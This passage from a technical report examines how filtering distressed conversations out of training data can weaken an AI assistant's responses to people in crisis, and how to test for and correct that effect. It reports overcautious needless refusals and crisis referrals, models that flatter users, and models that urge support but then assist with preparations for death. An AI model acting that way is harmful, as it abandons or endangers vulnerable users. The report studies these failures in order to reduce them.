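*Rehearsal*, also called replay, mixes a small set of old examples into each new round. Early results were modest. When the 2023 researchers added 500 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers 19.7% of the time instead of 31.8%, still well above the original 5.5%. Doubling the safety examples didn't help further.

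Later methods worked better. Alssum and colleagues added safety examples equal to 5% of the new data. Three ways of using them kept the rate of harmful answers below 2% on all three tasks, including mathematics, which had otherwise raised it to 66.0%.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two forms of rehearsal, using 500 safety examples alongside 5,000 new ones in every round. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce a written safe reply. In matching, it learns to give each possible next word the same score as the original model did. The table gives averages over three of the six orders.

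| Training | Llama 3: harmful answers | Llama 3: needless refusals | Mistral: harmful answers | Mistral: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 52.1% | 4.8% |
| No rehearsal | 38.3% | 3.5% | 69.6% | 2.8% |
| Imitation | 1.2% | 24.9% | 1.0% | 28.0% |
| Matching | 4.9% | 4.5% | 46.7% | 7.9% |
| Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 7.1% | 17.3% |

Matching preserves the original model's behaviour, including its faults, so it suits a developer who already likes how the assistant treats people in distress. Imitation can improve on the original but overshoots. The model's scores on the new tasks hardly differed between methods, so a developer who tracked only those scores would miss the extra refusals.

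The mix of rehearsal examples also matters. In the table, 70% of them were harmful requests with refusals, and the rest were harmless requests with helpful answers. With an even split, Mistral's refusal rate on a harder set of harmless requests was 11 to 15 percentage points lower, but its rate of harmful answers was 1 to 6 points higher. This is another reason to include conversations with people who are sad but safe in the rehearsal examples.

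Rehearsal doesn't always stop the decline. When Guo and colleagues mixed 10% safety data into every round, their model's score fell from 91.4 to 50.9 after five rounds, compared with 24.9 without the safety data. Their score includes truthfulness and bias, which examples of safe replies may not cover, and this could explain part of the difference from the other results.

Developers can also reduce forgetting without stored examples. Alssum and colleagues kept the model's internal activity on the new data close to that of the safe model, which kept the rate of harmful answers between 2.1% and 4.3%. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that some harmless examples erode safety much more than others, and that leaving out the more damaging ones preserved more of the model's safety.

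Turning off the wellbeing filter would add very little rehearsal. At OpenAI's rate of 0.05%, a random 5,000 messages would include two or three with signs of suicidal thoughts. These experiments added 250 to 500 safety examples to that much data. The risk of forgetting is therefore a strong reason to include good replies to distress in every round of training, but it does little to justify keeping all the distressed conversations.

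### How a small loss compounds

Forgetting changes the model even if its training data stay the same, whereas compounding happens through changes in the data, because each version of the assistant writes the replies used to train the next.

In the earlier example with 1,000 ambiguous messages, the filter kept 60% of the replies that asked about safety and 90% of the rest, which cut the share that asked from 50% to 40%. Suppose the developer trains the next version to imitate the remaining replies and releases it, and another 1,000 people send the same message. The filter again keeps 60% and 90%. Each round therefore multiplies the odds of a safety question by

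k = 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3.

The odds start at 1, so after n rounds they are (2/3)^n. After five rounds they are about 0.13, so 11.6% of replies include a question about safety.

This assumes that each version copies the mix of remaining replies exactly and learns about this message from nothing else. It also assumes that half the senders are in crisis in every round and that they disclose it at the same rates as before. The result depends heavily on the share in crisis:

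| Assumptions | k | Share that asks after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of senders in crisis | 0.67 | 11.6% |
| 10% in crisis | 0.94 | 42.2% |
| 1% in crisis | 0.99 | 49.2% |
| 10% in crisis, and the question itself triggers false alarms | 0.76 | 19.7% |

If 10% of senders were in crisis, the share would take about 32 rounds to fall as far as it does in five rounds when 50% are, or more than two and a half years of monthly updates. The decline is much faster in the last row, which again uses a 20% rate of false alarms. Developers should therefore fix those false alarms before they worry about slow compounding from true disclosures.

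No published experiment has measured this decline in a deployed assistant, and the calculation doesn't apply directly to a pipeline like Meta's, which doesn't copy old replies.

A fixed share of rehearsal data stops the fall. Let p be the current share of replies that ask about safety. Let h be the share of training examples for this message that come from a rehearsal set in which every reply asks. The next version then asks at the rate

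p_next = (1 − h) × kp / (kp + 1 − p) + h.

If p starts above h / (1 − k), it falls to that value and stays there. For k = 2/3 the value is 3h, so the share p settles at 30% if 10% of the examples are rehearsal and stays at 50% if one in six is.

| Round | No rehearsal | 10% rehearsal | One in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 46.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 30.8% | 42.6% | 50.0% |
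| 3 | 22.9% | 39.8% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 16.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 11.6% | 35.7% | 50.0% |
| Eventually | 0% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

If only 10% of senders are in crisis, about 3% rehearsal data holds the share at 50%. The 3% is measured against training examples for similar messages, so the amount needed is tiny compared with the whole training set. But the developer has to include it in every round, because a single batch of good examples raises the share once and then the decline resumes.

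As the effect compounds, the filter removes fewer conversations, because an assistant that asks less often receives fewer disclosures. On a dashboard, this can look like an improvement. In the first example, the filter removes 250 of the first 1,000 conversations but only about 135 of the 1,000 that follow the fifth round, even though the number of people in crisis hasn't changed.

### When people leave

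Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied systems that retrain on data from whoever keeps using them. In their model, the expected number of users from a group in the next round is

N_next = N × v(R) + b,

where N is the current number, R is the average error the group experiences, v(R) is the fraction who stay, and b is the number of newcomers. The fraction who stay falls as the error rises.

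Suppose 900 ordinary users and 100 users in distress start using an assistant each round. If 90% of both groups stay each round, people in distress eventually make up 10% of users. If half of those in distress stay instead, the numbers settle at 900 / 0.1 = 9,000 ordinary users and 100 / 0.5 = 200 in distress, so their share falls to 2.2%. Their share stays above zero because new people in distress keep arriving.

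Retraining can make the imbalance worse, because most training minimises the average error, and a smaller group counts for less in an average. Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of users. The right answer is −1 for the first group and +1 for the second. The error is the squared distance from the right answer, and a fraction e^(−error) of users stay. When the groups are equal in size, the answer with the lowest average error is 0, which treats both the same. If chance makes the first group 55% of users, that answer moves to −0.1. The errors become 0.81 and 1.21, so 44% of the first group stay but only 30% of the second. The larger group's share then grows a little every round, even if equal numbers of new users join each group.

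In one simulation from *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), two groups of equal size began with similar, high accuracy, but after 500 rounds almost no data came from one of them. The paper also found that such gaps can grow under fairly mild conditions, and suggested measuring how real users come and go.

Hashimoto and colleagues asked people to copy tweets with an autocomplete system, then asked whether they would keep using it. For tweets in African-American English, a training method that gives more weight to large errors raised estimated retention from 0.70 to 0.85. The researchers used 1,000 people's answers to simulate later rounds, so they didn't observe anyone leaving.

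The evidence for chatbots is even thinner. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, and interviewed 16 of them. They describe earlier work in which users experienced refusals as abandonment. Participants also rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), and the average rating was 3.64 among users and 4.07 among professionals. The examples came from news stories and Reddit discussions, where complaints are over-represented, and the ratings don't show whether anyone stopped using a chatbot.

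Leaving is also harder to interpret in a crisis than in autocomplete. Someone may close the chat because the reply was useless, or because they have called a friend. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used conversational AI in a mental health crisis, one respondent got frustrated when the assistant kept recommending a helpline, and went to sleep without calling one. 16% of respondents reported simply going to sleep afterwards, which the researchers considered less desirable than seeking help but still a sign that the immediate danger had eased. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* notes that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line. A developer therefore can't tell whether a user was helped just because they left after a referral.

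The 2018 model also treats groups as fixed, but a person can be in crisis in March and fine in April. And some people in distress may use an assistant more, not less, because they have nobody else to talk to.

If the wellbeing filter already removes nearly every distressed conversation, the training data hardly changes when these users leave. Their leaving matters more for the conversations with veiled distress that the filter misses, and for the audit sample, which would contain fewer cases for reviewers to learn from.

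### What to log each round

A developer can tell these effects apart by keeping a few measurements from every round:

| Measurement | Forgetting | Compounding | People leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to a fixed set of messages | Worsen on many subjects, including refusals | Change mainly for messages the filter affects | No change at first |
| Share of replies that ask about safety, before and after filtering | About the same | Lower after filtering, and the next version follows | About the same |
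| Share of users with signs of distress who return, compared with others | No change at first | No change at first | Falls before the replies change |

The fixed messages should include harmful requests, vague signs of distress, and expressions of sadness from people who are safe. Guo and colleagues tested refusals in a similar way after each round, using 200 harmful requests kept out of training. If the refusal rate had fallen more than 5% below its original level, they ran a short corrective rehearsal.

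Developers should compare each version with the original as well as with the previous one. If 10% of senders are in crisis, the share of replies that ask about safety falls by only 1.6 percentage points in the first round. Detecting that reliably would take thousands of replies from each version. After 15 rounds, the share would be 28% instead of 50%, a difference that would be easy to detect with a sample of 200.

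To measure returns, the developer needs the number of new users in each group, the number who come back within a fixed period, and how their last conversation ended. The number of conversations the filter removes is also worth recording, but a drop would be hard to interpret on its own because it could happen if the assistant asked fewer questions, if distressed users left, or if fewer users were in crisis.

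Two training experiments can separate forgetting from compounding. In the first, the developer trains the original model on the latest data instead of updating the latest version. This removes the forgetting from earlier rounds, but any compounding remains because the latest assistant wrote the replies in the data. In the second, the developer keeps updating the latest version but reuses data from before the first filtered release. This stops the compounding, so any further decline is probably due to forgetting.

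## Test the assistant on the people whose conversations were removed

An ordinary test of a new assistant can't show the harm a wellbeing filter does, because it includes very few conversations with the people the filter affects. If we again suppose that 0.15% of conversations come from people in crisis, a random sample of 10,000 includes about 15 such conversations. If the assistant fails in 3 of those 15, its true failure rate with people in crisis could be from 4% to 48%, at 95% confidence.

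A test drawn from filtered traffic is worse because it contains even fewer crisis conversations. The filter in the earlier example caught 80% of them, so about 3 of the 15 would remain, probably the ones with the least visible distress. An assistant that failed all three could still score 99.97% on the test. A good test needs roughly 630 crisis conversations, and collecting that many would take 420,000 random conversations from unfiltered traffic or about two million from filtered traffic.

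### Simulated users can inherit the filter

Developers can get around the shortage with simulated users, language models that play the human side of a conversation, but a simulator trained on filtered chats has the same gap. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) trained one called UserLM-2.0 on the "non-toxic" part of WildChat-4.8M, which lacks the conversations flagged for self-harm. The simulated users' goals come from the same chats. Training rewards the simulator for messages that a classifier can't distinguish from real users' messages in these chats, so it has little training in writing like someone in crisis.

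The usual alternative is to ask an ordinary assistant to play the user. It sticks to the assigned problem but writes polished, exhaustive messages, which makes it a poor substitute for someone who hints at suicide in four words. In tests by Gul and colleagues, only 10.2% of the conversations in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the user passed as natural, compared with 71.8% for UserLM-2.0.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, adjusted the simulated users in a large August 2026 evaluation to match patterns in real chats. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns instead of the conversations, according to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026). A developer can do something similar with the audit sample. Reviewers note how people in the removed conversations write, what they ask for and how long they take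 to mention the danger. Clinicians then write new cases with the same features, so the test contains nobody's private messages.

### Choose the cases

The test should vary the features that could affect whether the filter removes a conversation or how the assistant answers it.

| Feature | Versions to include |
|---|---|
| Severity | A passive wish to be dead, suicidal thoughts, a plan, a recent attempt |
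| Wording | Explicit, indirect, or hidden in a request such as help with a farewell letter |
| Length | One message, a few messages, dozens of messages |
| Language | Every language with many users, plus dialects and mixed languages |
| Kind of distress | Suicide, self-harm, psychosis, mania, eating disorders |
| Ordinary sadness, as a control | Grief, exam stress, a breakup, loneliness |

The test needs the most cases at the middle levels of severity. Petrova (2025), in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*, describes a test in which three chatbots did well on questions with very low or very high risk but were inconsistent in between. The test also needs cases with indirect wording. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, designed by 50 clinicians and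 run by the company Mpathic. The models generally handled explicit risk better than unclear cases, and they missed more in conversations about eating disorders. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes safeguards for suicide that companies haven't extended to most other conditions. A test limited to suicide would therefore miss much of what a broad filter removes.

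Results for short conversations don't predict results for long ones. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with user messages written by clinicians. The models scored 74.2% on conversations with a single message and 68.5% on those with several, nearly always three. But in a study of delusions covered by 404 Media, the safer models became more cautious as the conversation went on.

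DistressBench is in English and assumes American crisis services. Other languages need their own test cases as well as local helpline numbers. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which attacks on safety guardrails succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% when the messages mixed languages.

The control cases are hard to write because experts disagree about where a crisis begins. When four experts labelled messages for *Between Help and Harm*, one expert found no crisis in about half of the messages that another called an anxiety crisis. Several clinicians should therefore label each control case, and the developer should report the cases they disagree on separately.

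At least some of the simulated users should be able to answer questions. In DistressBench, the user's messages are fixed in advance, so a safety question can't change what the user discloses. Yet a filter that reads ahead removes the conversations in which such a question led someone to disclose a crisis. To test the effect of removing them, the developer can give each simulated user a hidden level of risk, tell them to reveal it only if the assistant asks, and count how many hidden risks each version of the assistant uncovers.

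### Score underreaction and overreaction separately

The *underreaction rate* is the share of people at risk who get a weaker response than clinicians consider necessary. The *overreaction rate* is the share of people who are sad but safe and get a crisis response. Suppose a test has equal numbers of people from each group. The old assistant underreacts to 10% of the people at risk and overreacts to 10% of the others, while the new one underreacts to 18% and overreacts to 2%. Both pass 90% of the cases, but the new assistant fails nearly twice as many people at risk.

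Many tests measure only one of these errors. Every user in DistressBench is in crisis, so an assistant could give a hotline number to everyone who mentioned a bad day without lowering its score. Anthropic tests for needless refusals and found them in at most 0.075% of replies to harmless requests. But those requests were about subjects such as suicide prevention research, so the result doesn't show how the models treat a grieving man who wants help with his thank-you cards.

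Clinicians should decide in advance what a good reply to each case contains, and write it down as separate yes-or-no criteria. In DistressBench, each conversation has about ten criteria, with weights from 1 to 20. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and ℓᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if not, the score is

S = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

A reply that recognises the danger (weight 10) and names a crisis line (weight 8), but does nothing to calm the situation (weight 6), scores 18/24, or 75%. Separate criteria also catch replies that mix good and bad, which a test that only looked for a helpline would pass. In Transluce's tests, for example, models sometimes urged the user to seek support and then wrote the suicide story or helped with the preparations for death that the user had asked for.

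Clinicians can't read every reply, so language models usually do the grading. Rein and colleagues chose their three model graders by testing 455 combinations on 75 conversations that clinicians had graded. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The chosen graders' agreement with individual clinicians was 0.73, higher than the clinicians' agreement with one another, which was 0.64. The grading worked only for the last reply in each conversation. When clinicians tried to mark the turn at which a conversation went wrong, their agreement was about 0.03, and Rein and colleagues abandoned the measure.

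Graders can also differ in strictness. When BN and colleagues had models grade the same set of replies for therapeutic appropriateness, Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average score of 0.52 and GPT-5.4 gave 0.90. A developer who changes the grader between two versions of the assistant could easily mistake the difference between graders for a change in the assistant.

### How many cases the test needs

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true pass rates of two versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

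n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases for each version. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Fall in the pass rate | Cases per version |
|---|---|
| 91% to 89% | 3,500 |
| 91% to 86% | 630 |
| 91% to 81% | 185 |
| 91% to 76% | 90 |

The developer needs this many cases for each group it wants to judge separately. Four levels of severity, two kinds of wording and three languages make 24 groups, and detecting a five-point decline in each would take about 15,000 cases. It is more practical to choose one main comparison in advance, such as indirect messages of moderate severity, and give it 630 cases. The developer can still detect large declines in groups with fewer cases.

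The developer needs fewer cases if it tests both versions on the same ones. Suppose the new version fails where the old one passed on 7% of all cases, and passes where the old one failed on 2%. The pass rate again falls by five points, but about 280 cases are now enough, because the 91% of cases on which the versions agree no longer add noise.

Unreliable grading makes the test less sensitive. If two clinicians agree 74% of the time, the middle of the range for OpenAI's clinicians, and disagree only because each makes independent mistakes, each is wrong about 15% of the time. A true fall from 91% to 86% would then look like a fall of 3.5 points, and detecting it would take about 2,300 cases per version if each version were tested on a separate set. A majority vote of three clinicians would reduce that to about 1,100. Voting helps less if the clinicians disagree about what good care is.

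Even a perfect test score can't rule out rare but serious failures. If an assistant makes no such mistake in 300 independent cases, its failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, found by solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 for p. Roughly 1.35 million people a week may show ChatGPT explicit signs of suicidal planning, and 1% of them is 13,500 people.

### Train the assistant with and without the filter

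A decline between two releases doesn't show that the filter caused it, because a new release usually differs in many ways. An ablation isolates the filter. The developer starts from one checkpoint and trains three versions, with the same settings and the same safety examples:

- one on the filtered conversations
- one on all the conversations, including those the filter would remove
- one on all the conversations minus a random selection, as large as the number the filter removes

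If the filter does harm, the filtered version should do worse than both other versions, mainly on indirect messages. If the filtered version does no worse than the version with random removals, the filter probably isn't the cause of any loss. The unfiltered version was trained on conversations with people in crisis, so the developer needs permission to use those conversations and should not release that version publicly.

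Training with the same recipe twice also produces different assistants by chance, and adding test cases doesn't remove the difference. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between one run of each version has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a five-point gap would be only moderately convincing. With three runs of each version, the standard error drops to 1.2 points.

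One round of training may have too small an effect to measure, so the developer should run several. Each version of the assistant has to write the replies for the next round, but nobody should let people in crisis talk to an experimental assistant. Simulated users would have to take their place, which is another reason to build them well.

The developer should keep the finished models and test them all in the same period. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that one commercial model's behaviour had completely reversed when it was reached through the same access point two months later. Comparing a current assistant's scores with those in an old report is therefore risky.

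### How current assistants respond to people in crisis

Assistants have improved a great deal at handling obvious crises. In OpenAI's October 2025 tests, the updated GPT-5's automated score rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 27% to 92% on psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. Clinicians who reviewed 630 responses about suicide and self-harm found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad replies, so these error rates don't describe everyday use. Given how often the clinicians disagreed, the results are better evidence of a large improvement than of any exact pass rate.

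Anthropic's results depend heavily on the form of the test. One of its tests uses real conversations about mental health struggles that users shared through the feedback button. The new model has to continue them from the middle, as though it had written the earlier replies itself. Older versions of Claude wrote those replies, and some were poor, so the test measures whether a model can recover from a bad start.

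| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversation with several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 look almost equally good on single messages, but on real conversations Opus 4.1 did well about a third of the time and Opus 4.5 nine times in ten. A developer who tested a filter only on single, explicit messages could miss a difference of that size. The real conversations are also a selected sample, since they come only from people who pressed the feedback button.

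Averages over many subjects can hide failures in the same way. *Between Help and Harm* tested five models on 2,044 messages, 60% of which contained no crisis, and collected three replies to each. xAI's Grok 4 Fast got the lowest score, which marks harmful content, on 2.79% of its replies overall but on 17.51% of its replies to messages about self-harm. The other four models' rates on self-harm ranged from under 1.2% to 4.80%. All five had trouble with indirect messages. When a user asked whether they could hurt themselves without feeling pain, GPT-4o mini replied with a list of medical explanations and no question about why the user wanted to know. The paper describes this weakness as recurring but gives no rate for it. GPT-4o mini also graded the replies.

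In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 43 clinicians and trainees played fictional clients who revealed seven suicide risk factors one at a time, in varying order, and rated 829 replies from the open model OLMo 2. The more risk factors a client had revealed, the less likely the model was to invite them to keep talking. Good clinical practice is to do the opposite, because talking directly about suicide doesn't give people the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts.

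*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published by TIME in October 2026, reports on new research in which chatbots were good at noticing distress but frequently failed to refer people to help. The research is very probably DistressBench, which came out that month with the same finding. The best of its 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2, earned 88.4% of the available score, and the median model earned 71.4%. The clinicians' own ideal answers earned 98.7%, though they wrote these with the criteria in front of them.

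| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Give suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |

The models were better at avoiding mistakes than at doing something useful. Even when a model had fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one of the resources or safety steps that clinicians had asked for in 35.3% of conversations. But most of these failures were incomplete or generic advice rather than no advice. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Outright omissions were more common in an earlier study of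 simulated teenagers, where general chatbots gave no appropriate referral in about 25% of conversations, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*.

The DistressBench scores also favour long replies, which have more chances to meet each criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote the longest replies, and adjusting for length would move it from first place to seventh. That adjustment may be too harsh, because including a safety plan makes a reply longer. The low scores for disclaimers deserve little weight, since the software that drafted the criteria included one about disclaimers for every conversation.

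Transluce's evaluation covers the most models, with more than 50,000 simulated conversations across 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models were much better with users in obvious crisis but still struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide. Distress in such requests is often indirect, so this is roughly where the hypothesis would predict trouble. But any assistant would find these requests difficult, because most people who ask for a sad story just want the story.

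### Other explanations for the failures

These studies all tested finished models, so none shows that a wellbeing filter caused the failures. Several other causes could produce them, and some fit the results better.

In DistressBench, Rein and colleagues showed each of 22 models one of its own inadequate replies beside a better one and asked which it would rather send. In a separate trial, they stated the criterion and asked which reply met it. Of the score the models had lost, 85.0% was for criteria they could apply when told but didn't prefer to follow, and only 4.1% was for criteria they couldn't apply. The 85.0% is probably too high, since the models chose the better reply more often when another model had written it. Even so, lack of knowledge seems to explain only a small part of the models' failures.

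The DistressBench results don't fit well with the simplest form of the hypothesis, that filtering mainly lowered an assistant's estimate of the risk. If it had, most failures should have begun with the assistant not recognizing the risk, but assistants usually recognized it and then responded badly. Filtering could still be responsible by removing good replies from the training data, but safety training that teaches the same short script for every crisis would have much the same effect.

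A filter in the live system can also look like a fault in the model. One of the 25 models returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. This happened in 34.2% of the conversations that followed an escalating pattern and in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. Retraining the model would not fix empty replies caused by a filter, so tests should run both with the live filters and without them.

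The strongest rival explanation is that safety training makes the models overreact. BN and colleagues tested four models on 250 moments from simulated sessions of prolonged exposure therapy, in which a patient with post-traumatic stress describes a terrible memory aloud. The therapist is supposed to help the patient stay with the memory, because avoiding it keeps the fear alive. The models often interrupted by telling patients to breathe and feel their feet on the floor, or by assuring them that they were safe. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told a person remembering a hostage situation to follow police instructions. The graders objected to 274 replies because they brought up crisis lines or emergency services when the exercise didn't call for them.

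BN and colleagues blame safety-focused reinforcement learning, which rewards models for soothing people and referring them elsewhere. This is plausible, but the four models differ in more than their safety training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for only 2 of the 274 unwanted crisis referrals and Gemini for 139, so safety training needn't have this effect. A wellbeing filter could contribute to the problem. Many classifiers flag trauma therapy as a crisis, so a filter would tend to remove it and leave the model with few examples of a calm reply. The paper's most dramatic result, a collapse in quality at the highest level of risk, is based on only six of the 250 moments.

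*Risk and Refusal* provides better causal evidence. It found that learning to refuse other kinds of request had led some models to turn suicidal people away. These refusals can also look like underreaction. GPT-4o mini often told people with suicidal thoughts that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed, and 27% of its replies to such messages got middling scores in *Between Help and Harm*. Someone in crisis may feel abandoned by a reply like this, as users in Tang and colleagues' research described. A grader who only asks whether the assistant did enough would count it as too little concern, even though overcautious training may have caused it. Graders should therefore record separately whether the reply recognised the danger, offered help and kept the conversation open.

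Open refusal probably explains less about the newest models. Rein and colleagues found no blanket refusals even when users stated their intentions explicitly. Developers' own choices may matter more. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more than Opus 4.5, where it reduced the pushback because users could find Haiku's excessive. When asked to continue conversations in which an older model might have been flattering the user, Haiku 4.5 corrected course 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 only 10%.

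To separate the effect of the filter from that of safety training, a developer can train four versions of the assistant, with or without the filter, and with either the usual safety examples or a broader set that includes indirect messages and people who are sad but safe.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The filter raises underreaction with the usual examples but not with the broader set | The filter does harm, and better examples make up for it |
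| The filter raises underreaction with both sets | The examples don't replace what the filter removes |
| The broader set reduces overreaction, with or without the filter | The usual safety examples cause the overreaction |
| Neither change matters, but all four versions do worse than the starting checkpoint | Forgetting, or something else in the new data |

Outside researchers could run a small version of this experiment on OLMo 2, because its training data and code are public. They already know that it withdraws from people at risk, so they could retrain it with different data and see whether it still does.

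## Correct the training data with weights and selection models

If tests or an audit show that the wellbeing filter distorts the training data, a developer can try to correct the data without changing the filter. The easiest methods need only a count of the removed conversations. Others need people to read some of those conversations, or a statistical model of how the filter works.

We can test these methods on the example with 1,000 ambiguous messages because we know the true values. Before the filter removed the 250 conversations with a disclosure, half of the senders were in crisis and half of the replies asked about safety. Among the 750 left, the shares are 33% and 40%. A good correction would bring both back to 50%.

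### Weight by the chance of being kept

*Inverse-probability weighting* lets the remaining conversations stand in for similar ones that the filter removed. If the filter keeps one in four conversations of some kind, each remaining one counts four times. In general, let πᵢ be the chance that the filter keeps a conversation like conversation i. Its weight is

wᵢ = 1 / πᵢ,

and the corrected rate of some feature y, such as being in crisis, is

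Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where both sums run over the conversations that remain. In training, the developer multiplies each conversation's loss, the error that training tries to reduce, by its weight.

Deciding what counts as "a conversation like this one" is hard. Grouping conversations by opening message, the obvious choice, leaves the crisis rate at 33%, because all 1,000 people sent the same message. The filter kept 750 of their conversations, so each one gets a weight of 1,000 / 750 = 1.33, and equal weights don't change the rate.

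The developer could also base the weights on the assistant's reply. The filter kept 300 of the 500 conversations with a safety question and 450 of the 500 without one, so the weights are 1.67 and 1.11. The table shows the result of this and other choices.

| Weights based on | Crisis rate | Share of replies that ask |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 33% | 40% |
| Opening message | 33% | 40% |
| Message and reply | 31% | 50% |
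| Message and crisis | 50% | 35% |
| Message, reply and crisis | 50% | 50% |

Weighting by message and reply restores the share of replies that ask a safety question, which is what matters for imitation. It would also stop the decline over repeated rounds of training. It is also easy to do, because software can count the safety questions in removed conversations without anyone reading them. However, it makes the crisis rate slightly worse and, among people in crisis, gives extra weight to the 50 safety questions that did not lead to a disclosure.

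The last row gets both rates right, but the developer would need to know which of the remaining users were in crisis, and none of them disclosed it.

Even those weights can't restore the disclosures. The filter removes every conversation that contains one, so π is zero for those conversations and their weight would be 1 / 0. The share of safety questions that lead to a disclosure therefore stays at 0% under any weights, instead of returning to 40%.

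He and colleagues give the general condition for this kind of correction in experiments. If z is a group, such as severely ill patients, and P(z) is its true share of the population, then the corrected result of a treatment x is

P(y after x) = Σ P(y after x | z, S=1) × P(z), summed over the groups z.

Weighting works if selection is unrelated to the outcome within each group. In a pneumonia example, half of the population is severely ill but 70% of the trial's patients are, so the researchers can give the severe cases less weight. If conversations are grouped by opening message, the condition fails, because among people who open the same way, those in crisis are more likely to disclose it later and have their conversations filtered out.

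### How OpenAI reweighted the data for DALL·E 2

OpenAI used such weights on a large scale for its image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered violent and sexual images out of a training set of hundreds of millions. To check the effect, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men.

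OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased. It then compared how often certain words appeared in the captions before and after filtering. The filters reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The count took only a few minutes, and a developer could do the same for a wellbeing filter with words such as "funeral", "exhausted" and "therapist".

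OpenAI explains its correction with an invented set of half cat and half dog photos. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining photos show cats. Doubling the loss for every dog restores the balance. For the real data, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and used the weight

w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

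An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Filtering had reduced the frequencies of the two words by 14% and 6%, but after weighting, the changes were only about one percentage point in either direction. A model fine-tuned with the weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples OpenAI had found. OpenAI cautions that word frequency is only a proxy for bias.

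OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier simple because a very powerful one could have learned the filter's exact rule, which would have given every remaining image the same weight. A simple classifier picks up broad categories instead, so a harmless picture of a woman can get extra weight to make up for a removed one.

This suited OpenAI because it wanted women back in the data without the sexual images. A developer with a wellbeing filter can use weights in a similar way to compensate for false alarms. In the funeral example, the filter kept 615 of 1,000 messages from people who had been crying since a funeral. Giving each of these messages a weight of 1.63 would restore grief to its original frequency in the training data. But 7.3% of them would come from people in crisis, compared with the true 5%. The weights would also add no examples of the disclosures that the filter was built to remove.

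OpenAI set its filters for DALL·E 2 to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant many false alarms, reasoning that it's easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, most of which didn't break OpenAI's rules. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for the worst material. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this produced more training data and reduced the bias against images of women. Making fewer filtering mistakes may therefore be better than correcting them with weights.

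### Bounds that need no assumptions

If a developer has counted the removed conversations but can't look at any of them, it can still work out the highest and lowest possible crisis rates. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, known as *partial identification*. It starts from the identity

P(crisis) = P(crisis | kept) × P(kept) + P(crisis | removed) × P(removed).

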